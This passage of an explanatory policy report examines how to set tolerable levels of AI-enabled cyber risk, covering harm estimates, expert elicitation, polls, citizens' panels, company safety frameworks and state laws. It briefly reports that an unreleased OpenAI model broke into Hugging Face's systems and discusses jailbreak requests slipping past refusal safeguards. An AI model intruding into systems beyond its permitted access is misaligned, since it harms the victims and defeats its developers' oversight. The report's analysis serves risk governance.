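| Public service with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

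The factor for vetted users varies because identity checks would stop most amateurs but few government spies, who can pose as legitimate customers.

The authors compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure they borrow from state laws, although the laws apply it to a single incident and not to a year of mostly small crimes. To stay under $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to this share of full public access:

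- $100 billion baseline: 1 ÷ 13.58 = 7.4 per cent
- $500 billion baseline: 1 ÷ 67.9 = 1.5 per cent
- $1 trillion baseline: 1 ÷ 135.8 = 0.74 per cent

Uncertainty about the baseline is enough to change the permitted exposure tenfold. Statistics alone can't settle which line to follow, because the choice depends on how cautious a society wants to be when it doesn't know the answer.

### What drives the total

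Anterola and colleagues say that most of these inputs are their own assumptions. They fitted the ten types of attack so that the harms add up to $500 billion, and they had no source for the exposure factors. They advise against using the numbers in release decisions without independent validation. The vetted-user result is especially fragile, because it would cross $1 billion if the true exposure were a little over three times what they assumed.

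The test score also has little effect on the estimate. The first four rows of the table don't use it, and they account for $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion total. By the paper's figures, a model that never completed the intrusion would still add $49.9 billion in harm, GPT-5.5, with 2 out of 10, would add $55.9 billion, and a model with a perfect score would add $79.9 billion. Most of the estimated harm therefore comes from assumptions about phishing and fraud, which a test of network intrusion doesn't measure.

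The marginal risk therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion compared with a world without AI, $18 billion compared with a world that already has models scoring zero, and $12 billion compared with a world that already has GPT-5.5. The permitted exposure would rise from 1.5 per cent under the first baseline to 5.6 per cent under the second and 8.3 per cent under the third. A regulator cannot determine by measurement which baseline to use.

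The paper also reports an unresolved conflict in its evidence. Its total uses the 60 per cent success rate from the simulation. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, using figures from an earlier study of ransomware, gives a rate of 8.4 per cent, which would reduce the total to about $52.4 billion.

The number of attempts may be the weakest input. The authors assume that AI would add 5,000 ransomware attempts a year against large firms. The fastest run against the British institute's well-defended network cost about $50, and at that price one gang could pay for the computing for all 5,000 attempts with $250,000. The true cost would be higher, because the gang would still need people to choose victims and negotiate ransoms, and real networks have defenders. But the authors themselves warn that the number of attacks could come to depend on what AI can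 do rather than on how many criminals there are.

They make only one strong claim, that public release of such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year at any baseline in the interval. That claim is robust mainly because $1 billion is only 0.2 per cent of $500 billion, so almost anything that made criminals slightly more productive would exceed it. An online essay, *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?*, makes this objection to a $10 billion limit. If cybercrime costs over a trillion dollars a year, a 1 per cent gain in attackers' productivity exceeds the limit, and the same logic would seem to ban useful improvements to ordinary software. A fixed dollar limit makes sense only if somebody also counts the benefits.

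### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When data are missing, researchers can question a panel of experts in a structured way. Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), before Mythos Preview existed. Anterola and colleagues took the stage-by-stage figures above from this study, which they cite under the name of co-author Steve Barrett.

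The researchers described nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. They asked human experts about only one, in which a gang of about ten people uses ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For each number, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence.

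Before the panel started, the researchers estimated how many such gangs exist. They began with about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from its makers and judged that about 200 were gangs of the right size. They assumed that 40 per cent of these gangs attacked firms of the right size, which left 80. Of those, they assumed that 40 per cent both stole and locked files, which left 32, and that 29 per cent of the remaining gangs got in through software flaws, which left about 10. They gave a plausible range of 1 to 40.

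The second 40 per cent shows how uncertain such numbers are. Several of the researchers' sources reported data theft in 83 to 96 per cent of ransomware cases, but another found a second form of extortion in only about 41 per cent. They chose the 41 per cent figure as the most directly usable. If they had assumed that 90 per cent of gangs both stole and locked files, their estimate would have been about 21 gangs instead of 10. The researchers also tried three ways of estimating how many attacks each gang attempts in a year, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200.

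The panel agreed more closely about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1. But disagreement about quantities also grew as the experts considered more capable AI, for which a regulator would most want estimates.

Ideally, experts would report more uncertainty when their estimates were further from the group average. The correlation between the two varied widely, from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the figure for attackers without AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

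For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers replaced the panel with five simulated experts, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they tested this method on the ransomware case, the simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6 per cent of the humans', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger, in places more than ten times as large. The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases and lowered it in two. The researchers think the two decreases came partly from how the simulated experts handled uncertainty.

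Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right because nine people supplied the estimates for one case and a language model supplied the rest. The study is more useful as a record of where experts disagree. Its estimates were linked partly to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The best models solved around 60 per cent of the puzzles at the time of the study, but by July 2026 the best score was about 93 per cent. The panel's answers about a hypothetical AI that could solve every puzzle are therefore more relevant now, but the experts' estimates of quantities differed most in those answers.

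### Connecting the causes of harm

Multiplying three numbers doesn't show the reasons for each one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes showing those reasons in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that gives the possible states of each uncertain fact and their probabilities. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. When new evidence changes one probability, a computer can update all the others that depend on it.

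The paper gives phishing as an example. Its diagram connects a company's email filters and an AI model's language skills to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. The authors wanted to show how one could combine evidence that is now in separate reports. They didn't convene a panel or calculate a level of risk.

AI filters could offset some of the harm from AI-written phishing. In one experiment, 54 per cent of people clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. The same researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms. As a rough illustration, suppose that such a filter checked every message. If 2.75 per cent got through and 54 per cent of recipients then clicked, about 1.5 in every 100 AI-written messages would succeed, compared with 12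 in every 100 ordinary phishing messages sent without a filter.

That calculation assumes that everyone has the filter and that the messages it misses are no more persuasive than the rest. It still shows that an estimate based only on attackers' abilities can be wrong about whether harm will rise or fall. The answer depends on how many organisations would install the filter, which security staff can investigate but a test of the model can't reveal. Some of the data can also be biased, because it comes from industry reports, which the paper warns may overstate threats such as phishing to increase demand.

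A finished network could label the final result as low, medium, high or intolerable, but the paper calls deciding what counts as intolerable "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

### Rare disasters

An average can also hide the outcomes that people fear most. A 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion and a certain loss of $1 billion have the same expected harm, but a government could reasonably work much harder to avoid the first, so treating them as equal is a value judgement. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount, and they admit that their method handles extreme losses poorly.

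None of the ten types of attack in the worked example is specifically a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) concludes that worms could plausibly cause billions of dollars of additional damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the exploits they need. The conclusion is based on past cases, a model of attackers' abilities and motives, and a pilot survey of security experts and skilled forecasters.

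The worst events may have no past cases to learn from. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, making it about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Engineers can study whether that is physically possible, but they have no past cases from which to calculate how often it would happen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", and a single figure for the risk of such an attack would be a good example.

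### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The benefits are better documented than the harms, because software makers publish the flaws they fix. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London compares 13 large American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. After the launch, the number of flaws disclosed by the organisations with access more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them.

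Independent researchers earn rewards for reporting flaws. Those who had worked only on these organisations' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere, so some of the benefit reached companies that had no access to the model.

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the organisations' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, mainly because attackers were already exploiting a smaller share of the flaws at the time of disclosure. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and the share can fall simply because defenders disclose more flaws. For example, if attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4 per cent. If defenders then disclose 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, it falls to 0.5 per cent. The result is therefore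 good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that they reduced attacks.

Mosk also notes that Anthropic chose who received the model, and that he can't tell from his data whether users installed the fixes. Companies usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so unfixed flaws are mostly missing from the records he used.

Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws gives some idea of that queue. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. Only about 4 per cent therefore had a recorded fix. This doesn't contradict Mosk's finding, since large companies with paid security teams can probably repair their software much faster than volunteers who maintain a free program. Some repairs may also be missing from the ledger.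 But counting every discovery as a benefit would greatly overstate what defenders have gained so far.

Fixing a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Suppose, as an invented example, that this is true of 1 flaw in 100. The 217 fixes would then have stopped attackers from using about 2 flaws, and fixing all 5,083 would stop them from using about 51. The benefit would depend on which software contained those 51 flaws, since one in a widely used browser could matter more than all the others combined.

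### Subtracting one from the other

Anterola and colleagues assume no defensive benefit in their main calculation, then test what happens if AI also helps defenders against phishing, fraud and other common crime. If better defences stopped half of the added harm from these crimes, the total harm would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If they stopped all of it, $18.25 billion would remain. They conclude that the harm from public release would still be well above $1 billion.

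That test is too narrow, because better defences would also reduce crimes that would have happened without AI. If they cut the existing $500 billion of damage by 14 per cent, the $70 billion saved would outweigh the whole estimated harm. Nobody has shown that they would cut it that much, and the long queue of unrepaired flaws is a reason for doubt. But a regulator can't use a calculation that leaves out this benefit to judge whether a release would do more harm than good. The authors call their total an upper bound because it omits the benefit, although it could still be too low if AI adds many more attacks than they assume.

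The harm can also come before the benefit, because attackers can use a new exploit at once, while repairs take time to reach everyone. A release could cause a year of extra damage before bringing a decade of safer software. Deciding how much weight to give the people harmed in that first year is a value judgement, even when it is expressed as a discount rate.

The gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose an AI release saves the customers of large software companies $70 billion and costs small hospitals and their patients $60 billion. Subtracting the losses from the gains leaves a net benefit of $10 billion. Calling that an overall gain assumes that one group's savings can make up for another group's losses.

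## Consulting the people who would bear the harm

Small hospitals and their patients might well refuse to lose $60 billion so that the customers of large software companies could save $70 billion. An analyst who has calculated both sums still doesn't know what either group would accept. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to find out what risks people will accept from other dangerous technologies, either by studying how people behave or by asking them.

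### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who wanted technologists only to quantify risks, started with behaviour. Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, argued that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and harm through trial, error and correction. If so, accident records should show where those balances lie. Starr compared the death rates of activities such as driving and flying with estimates of their benefits in money. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose than from those imposed on them. The acceptable risk, R, also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, B:

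R ∝ B³

Doubling the benefit would therefore make eight times the risk acceptable.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got very different answers. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit would make about 3.5 times the risk acceptable. For involuntary activities, the power was about six, so doubling the benefit would make about 64 times the risk acceptable. The involuntary curve had only four points, and they dropped one, natural hazards, because Starr had assigned it no benefit. The cube rule also relied on miners' wages, but miners would earn something even if their work were safe. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary pay, risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra wage. They acknowledged that Starr had attached caveats to these relationships, which later readers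 often ignored.

Better data would not fully solve the problem, because accident records don't show what people knew or what choices they had. Otway and Cohen point out that Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold. More people may have driven because they could afford a car, not because they were content with the danger. Similarly, a patient who uses a hospital with poor computer security has not necessarily accepted the risk. The patient probably doesn't know about it, and there may be no other hospital nearby. Trial and error also takes time, and Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with a stronger model after about two months.

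### Asking people directly

In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants generally thought current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. They saw little connection between existing risks and benefits, but they would accept higher risks from more beneficial activities. Seventy-six members of one civic group can't represent a country, but their answers show that people may live with risks they don't find acceptable.

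Paul Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* helped explain why the public and experts disagree about risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of yearly deaths, but lay people also considered whether a risk was dreadful, unfamiliar or potentially catastrophic. An attack using a new AI model would be unfamiliar to most people, and its victims would not have chosen the risk. The public may therefore want a stricter limit than an estimate of average losses would suggest.

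Some critics reply that such fears come from ignorance or alarming news coverage, and that governments shouldn't give up lives to reduce dread. If the same budget could prevent either 10 dreaded deaths or 20 ordinary ones, preventing the 10 would be hard to defend. A regulator also can't work out what to do from a dread score alone. Fischhoff (1994) suggests in *Acceptable Risk* that the law should determine which features of a risk may count, and representative citizens should decide how much weight each deserves.

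Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a single acceptable level of risk. Fischhoff thinks the search for one is misguided because people accept courses of action, with their benefits, rather than risks alone. For example, the same driver may take an extra risk to pass a slow car and later postpone a trip to avoid drunk drivers.

Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The release that costs hospitals $60 billion would fail this test despite its net gain of $10 billion. It could pass if the winners used some of their savings to compensate the hospitals, perhaps by paying for better security.

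Taken literally, the rule would give everyone a veto, and people could hold out for far more compensation than they needed. Fischhoff would therefore use the values that reasonable people express when they have no veto. Someone who would risk malnutrition to avoid a trace of pesticide might not count as reasonable. This makes the rule workable, but it gives whoever defines "reasonable" considerable power over the result.

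### What the 2026 polls measured

Polls are the cheapest way to consult a whole country. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation, surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026) gives the margin of error as 2.9 percentage points in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report the answer options in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

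Two earlier surveys included more direct questions about who should set limits. AIPI, an advocacy group, questioned 1,007 likely voters in June for *AI Toplines* (2026). *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published by the technology think tank ITIF, describes a February survey of 1,976 adults. The table closely paraphrases the questions.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
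|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slow or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very or somewhat concerned 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Which concerns you more: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing so? | Humans 52%, AI agents 33% |
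| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| AIPI, June | Should companies or the federal government lead on safety standards and check compliance? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| ITIF, February | Must tech companies set limits on how people use their products, even if the government disagrees? | Yes 67% |

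Poll results can vary with the wording of the question, even when the subject is the same. In AP-NORC's poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. When Quinnipiac asked what companies should do about the pace, 77 per cent wanted them to slow down (47 per cent) or to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety (30 per cent).

A person could sensibly give both of the majority answers in the last two rows. Most people in the AIPI poll wanted the government to lead, but the question was about who should write safety rules for the companies. When most respondents to the ITIF survey wanted companies to defy the government, they probably had in mind a company refusing to take part in something dangerous. That survey also asked about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, at a time when the government was in dispute with Anthropic over military use.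 In an earlier Fox News poll with more options, voters divided almost evenly between the tech industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent), with 11 per cent choosing the president.

AIPI asked about government testing of models for national security risks, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and 59 per cent supported it while 23 per cent opposed it. Sixty-five per cent preferred compulsory review before release to voluntary review. In May, The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, in which 71 per cent of Republican voters preferred compulsory testing. These results suggest that voters of both parties want somebody to check the companies. They don't show how much cyber risk anyone would accept, and respondents may have been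 thinking mainly of bioweapons.

People can support government rules without trusting politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in company leaders. The 86 per cent support for independent standards may partly reflect distrust of both groups, but AIPI's question about who should lead did not list an independent body as an option.

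### From an attitude to a tolerance

A person who says AI is moving too fast may be worried about losing a job. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that the government should make protecting workers a high priority. People can also expect AI to bring both benefit and harm. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9 per cent agreed that it would make life worse, yet 69.5 per cent expected harmful unintended outcomes. A grave fear does not necessarily become a political priority either. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

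A tolerance for cyber risk must specify a harm, a probability, a period and a benefit. A useful survey question, with invented numbers, might read: "Releasing this model would raise the chance that your hospital loses its computers for a week next year from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. It would lower the chance that criminals empty your bank account from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Should the company release it?" An interviewer could raise the hospital figure step by step until the respondent said no. The highest figure the respondent accepted would be their limit for that benefit. None of the polls above asked anything like this.

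Even a well-worded question may get a poor answer if people have only a minute to think. Fischhoff warns that ordinary surveys can make fragmentary opinions look like firm values. He would assemble a random sample of citizens, like a jury, and give them time and help to work through the trade-offs. A random panel of 50 people is less precise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for AP-NORC. But a regulator may not need a precise answer. Suppose a release would raise the yearly risk of a hospital outage by 0.2 percentage points, and the highest increase each panel member would accept ranged from 0.5 to 3 points. Every member would then accept the release.

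Publishing the briefing papers and letting security practitioners with opposing views question each other in front of the panel would both make it harder for the organisers to sway the result. A larger survey could then ask several thousand people the panel's best questions. No citizens' panel appears to have considered AI cyber capability in this way yet.

Before making a rule final, an American agency normally publishes a draft, invites written comments from the public and responds to the important ones. This allows a water engineer, for example, to point out a danger that the agency missed. But people choose whether to comment, and a company with lawyers is much more likely to do so than a hospital patient, so the number of comments for and against a rule is a poor guide to public opinion. Public comment works best when there is a definite proposal to criticise, such as a numerical threshold.

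Affected sectors, such as hospitals or banks, could also have permanent seats on the body that sets the limit, which would give them continuing influence, unlike a single consultation. The R Street Institute wants the people and organisations concerned to help define acceptable AI risk, and suggests that this would also let them question whether regulation is needed at all. However, a hospital's representative may worry most about the cost of an outage, while its patients worry about delayed treatment. Fischhoff has a similar doubt about advocates and elected representatives who stand in for ordinary citizens, since they may report what they would like the public to want.

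Developers could consult the public about the limits they set on risk, but they would first have to state those limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. A citizens' panel can't usefully judge a promise to keep risk acceptable if the company hasn't said what it means by that.

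### People with more to lose than the average

A national sample can leave out the small group most at risk. Suppose releasing an AI model would cause 20 extra hospital outages a year in a country with 5,000 hospitals. The average hospital's yearly risk would rise by 0.4 percentage points. If all 20 outages hit 500 small hospitals with old software, their average risk would rise by 4 percentage points. A random panel of 50 citizens might include nobody who depends on one of those hospitals.

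An attack on a supplier can also harm hospitals. In June 2024, an attack on a pathology supplier forced London hospitals to cancel more than 10,000 appointments. Blood ran short, and delayed blood tests contributed to a patient's death. Hospital managers can say how long their staff could work on paper, but they may know little about their suppliers' security, so a consultation should include suppliers.

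Water utilities use computers to control pumps and chemicals, so an engineer may have to wait for a safe moment to install an update. A small utility may also have no full-time security staff. A small bank can often install updates quickly, but it usually buys its main software from an outside company and can't repair a flaw itself, so one supplier's delay could leave many banks exposed at once. A threshold based on how fast large technology companies repair their products would therefore underestimate the harm to both groups.

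Volunteer maintainers don't usually bear the direct losses from an attack, but every new report of a flaw takes some of their time, and most flaws in Anthropic's public ledger still have no recorded fix. If an AI company sent 50 reports at once to a volunteer who had 5 hours a week and needed 4 hours for each report, the work would take 40 weeks. If the company published the details after 90 days, the volunteer would have fixed about 16 flaws, and attackers could read the details of the 34 unfixed flaws.

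Maintainers could say in advance how many reports they can handle a month and whether they would accept a tested fix with each one. Their answers could change the estimated benefit as well as the estimated harm, because a model that finds 50 flaws a month helps much less if its users can repair only 5.

### What people can answer in advance

One objection is that cyber decisions are too urgent for consultation and depend too much on secrets. This is a good argument against asking a panel whether to release a particular model next Tuesday. Fischhoff avoids the problem by separating the general rule from its application. Citizens help decide which trade-offs are acceptable, and technical staff later work out whether a given technology meets that standard. A consultation held before anyone has built the next model could ask:

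- **Citizens:** How many extra hospital outages would you accept in return for a given fall in online fraud?
- **Citizens:** If experts' estimates of the harm differ tenfold, should officials plan for the middle estimate or the worst?
- **Hospitals, utilities and banks:** How long would an urgent repair take, and which services would you have to suspend?
- **Maintainers:** How much notice and help would you need before a company gives a stronger model to the public?

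People can answer these questions without knowing about an unfixed flaw in a particular pump. Officials would still need secret intelligence to apply the rule, and the public couldn't check that part. An independent reviewer with security clearance could compare the decision with the published rule. Outsiders can't make that comparison when a government keeps its framework unpublished, as the US government has done.

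The answers would go out of date, because people may change their minds as they learn more or suffer an attack. Otway and Cohen's objection to using past behaviour therefore applies to past consultations too. A yearly panel could revise the rule without delaying each release. It would need members from other countries before anyone could say that people there had consented to the rule, and their governments may not have access to the model. If a model creates a danger that no panel has considered, officials will have to act on their own judgement and put the question to the next panel.

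## Setting the threshold in company policy and in law

The companies that build AI models have written their own thresholds for cyber risk because no citizens' panel has yet said how much it would accept. A company usually starts with a disaster it wants to prevent and works out which abilities a model would need to cause it. Its staff then choose tests of those abilities and a score that triggers a warning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this score an "indicative threshold". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls it an "alert threshold", which a model should reach before it reaches the actual limit.

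OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers a model's test score together with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to mount attacks with the model, and then makes a "holistic judgment". If a model scored 72 per cent on a test with an alarm at 70, the committee could ask for more research, or decide that the test was unreliable and the model had not crossed the line, so an outsider who knew the score still couldn't predict the decision.

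### Three companies' lines

In July, Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used Google's framework from September 2025, but the April 2026 version has the same cyber threshold. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 wording when it classified GPT-6 Astra this September. The table paraphrases each threshold.

| Company and date of policy | What crosses the line | What the company must then do |
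|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that real attackers could use | Put safeguards in place before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Put safeguards in place during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |
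| Google (April 2026) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external release |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber line | Nothing, although the company still tests for cyber ability |

Before Anthropic dropped its cyber category, its policy described models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". The company wrote that it didn't yet know where to set the threshold or which safeguards to require.

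OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google's depends on how much harm would follow. For example, a model might be able to find and exploit flaws in the booking software that 2,000 hotels use, but fail against better-defended systems. If analysts estimated that a general release would let criminals break into 100 more hotels a year, at an average cost of $200,000 each, the added harm would be $20 million a year.

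This model probably crosses OpenAI's High threshold, because it automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. It probably doesn't cross Google's, because $20 million a year is hard to call severe. Anthropic has no such threshold.

Now suppose that 2,000 hospitals use the same software, and each break-in costs $50 million in closed wards and delayed treatment. The added harm rises to $5 billion a year. The model's abilities and test scores haven't changed, so OpenAI would still rate it High, but Google would probably have to place it above its line. If the hospitals replaced the software, the model could drop below that line again.

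Google's approach is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to check because someone has to estimate the harm, and the threshold doesn't define "severe" with a number. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same model crosses it.

OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get the most attention. These figures are OpenAI's reason for drawing its thresholds, but a tester can't use them to determine whether a particular model has crossed one.

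### Who signs off

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for its advice. The board can reverse a decision, and one of its committees can demand reports. But the chief executive accepts the risk on everyone else's behalf while running the business that profits from the release.

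Google's framework requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before external release, but doesn't specify who that is. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April update, calls its new governance section "thin". Vague responsibility is common in the industry. When Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's gave a detailed description of a role like a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score on that criterion was zero.

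OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule in the summer of 2026. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It was still rewriting the framework eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

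OpenAI slowed its work on Astra but didn't stop it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. It acted partly because of Astra's abilities and partly because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it broadly two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

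It is debatable whether this was the halt the framework required. Under the framework, OpenAI must stop until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are adequate.

The line did have some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, tightened security around its training and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber functions. It also trained Astra to refuse requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, the model refused 91.5 per cent of such requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. At that rate, about 85 of every 1,000 such requests would get past this safeguard, although other safeguards might catch some of them.

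OpenAI's framework calls for a pass mark for each safeguard, but the announcement didn't say what those marks were. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally didn't say how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked.

### When a competitor releases a similar model

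OpenAI and Google can both relax their requirements in response to what other companies do. If a rival releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60. OpenAI could in principle weaken its safeguards until they stop only 61, but it would have to argue that this adds little risk because attackers would otherwise use the rival's model.

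Google treats rivals' models as one factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its framework says that releasing a model probably adds little risk if a similar public model has few safeguards. Google does not attach any of OpenAI's three conditions to this. It compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, but can compare it with competitors' models to decide whether to release it anyway. A model could therefore be far over the threshold and still be acceptable.

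The argument for these clauses is strong when the rival model is free to download, as Kimi K3.1 Pro is. A company that heavily restricted an equally capable model would inconvenience defenders, while attackers could use Kimi instead.

But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry, since each company could cite the others to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change would at least let outsiders see this happening.

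### What legislatures have fixed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

These definitions specify how large a harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose one company accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to a billion-dollar attack, and another accepts a 1-in-50 chance. The expected harm is $100,000 a year for the first company and $20 million for the second. Neither law sets a numerical limit on risk that the second company would exceed.

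SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as one. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law has no penalty for failing to meet a shared standard. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less and to use vague wording that is hard to violate. The maximum fine is also only 0.1 per cent of the amount of damage that makes a risk catastrophic under the law.

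The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. The code requires the developer to state its criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, but lets the developer choose those criteria.

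| Law or code | What it fixes | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The size of a catastrophic harm, and a duty to publish a framework and follow it | How likely such a harm may be, and which abilities and tests to use |
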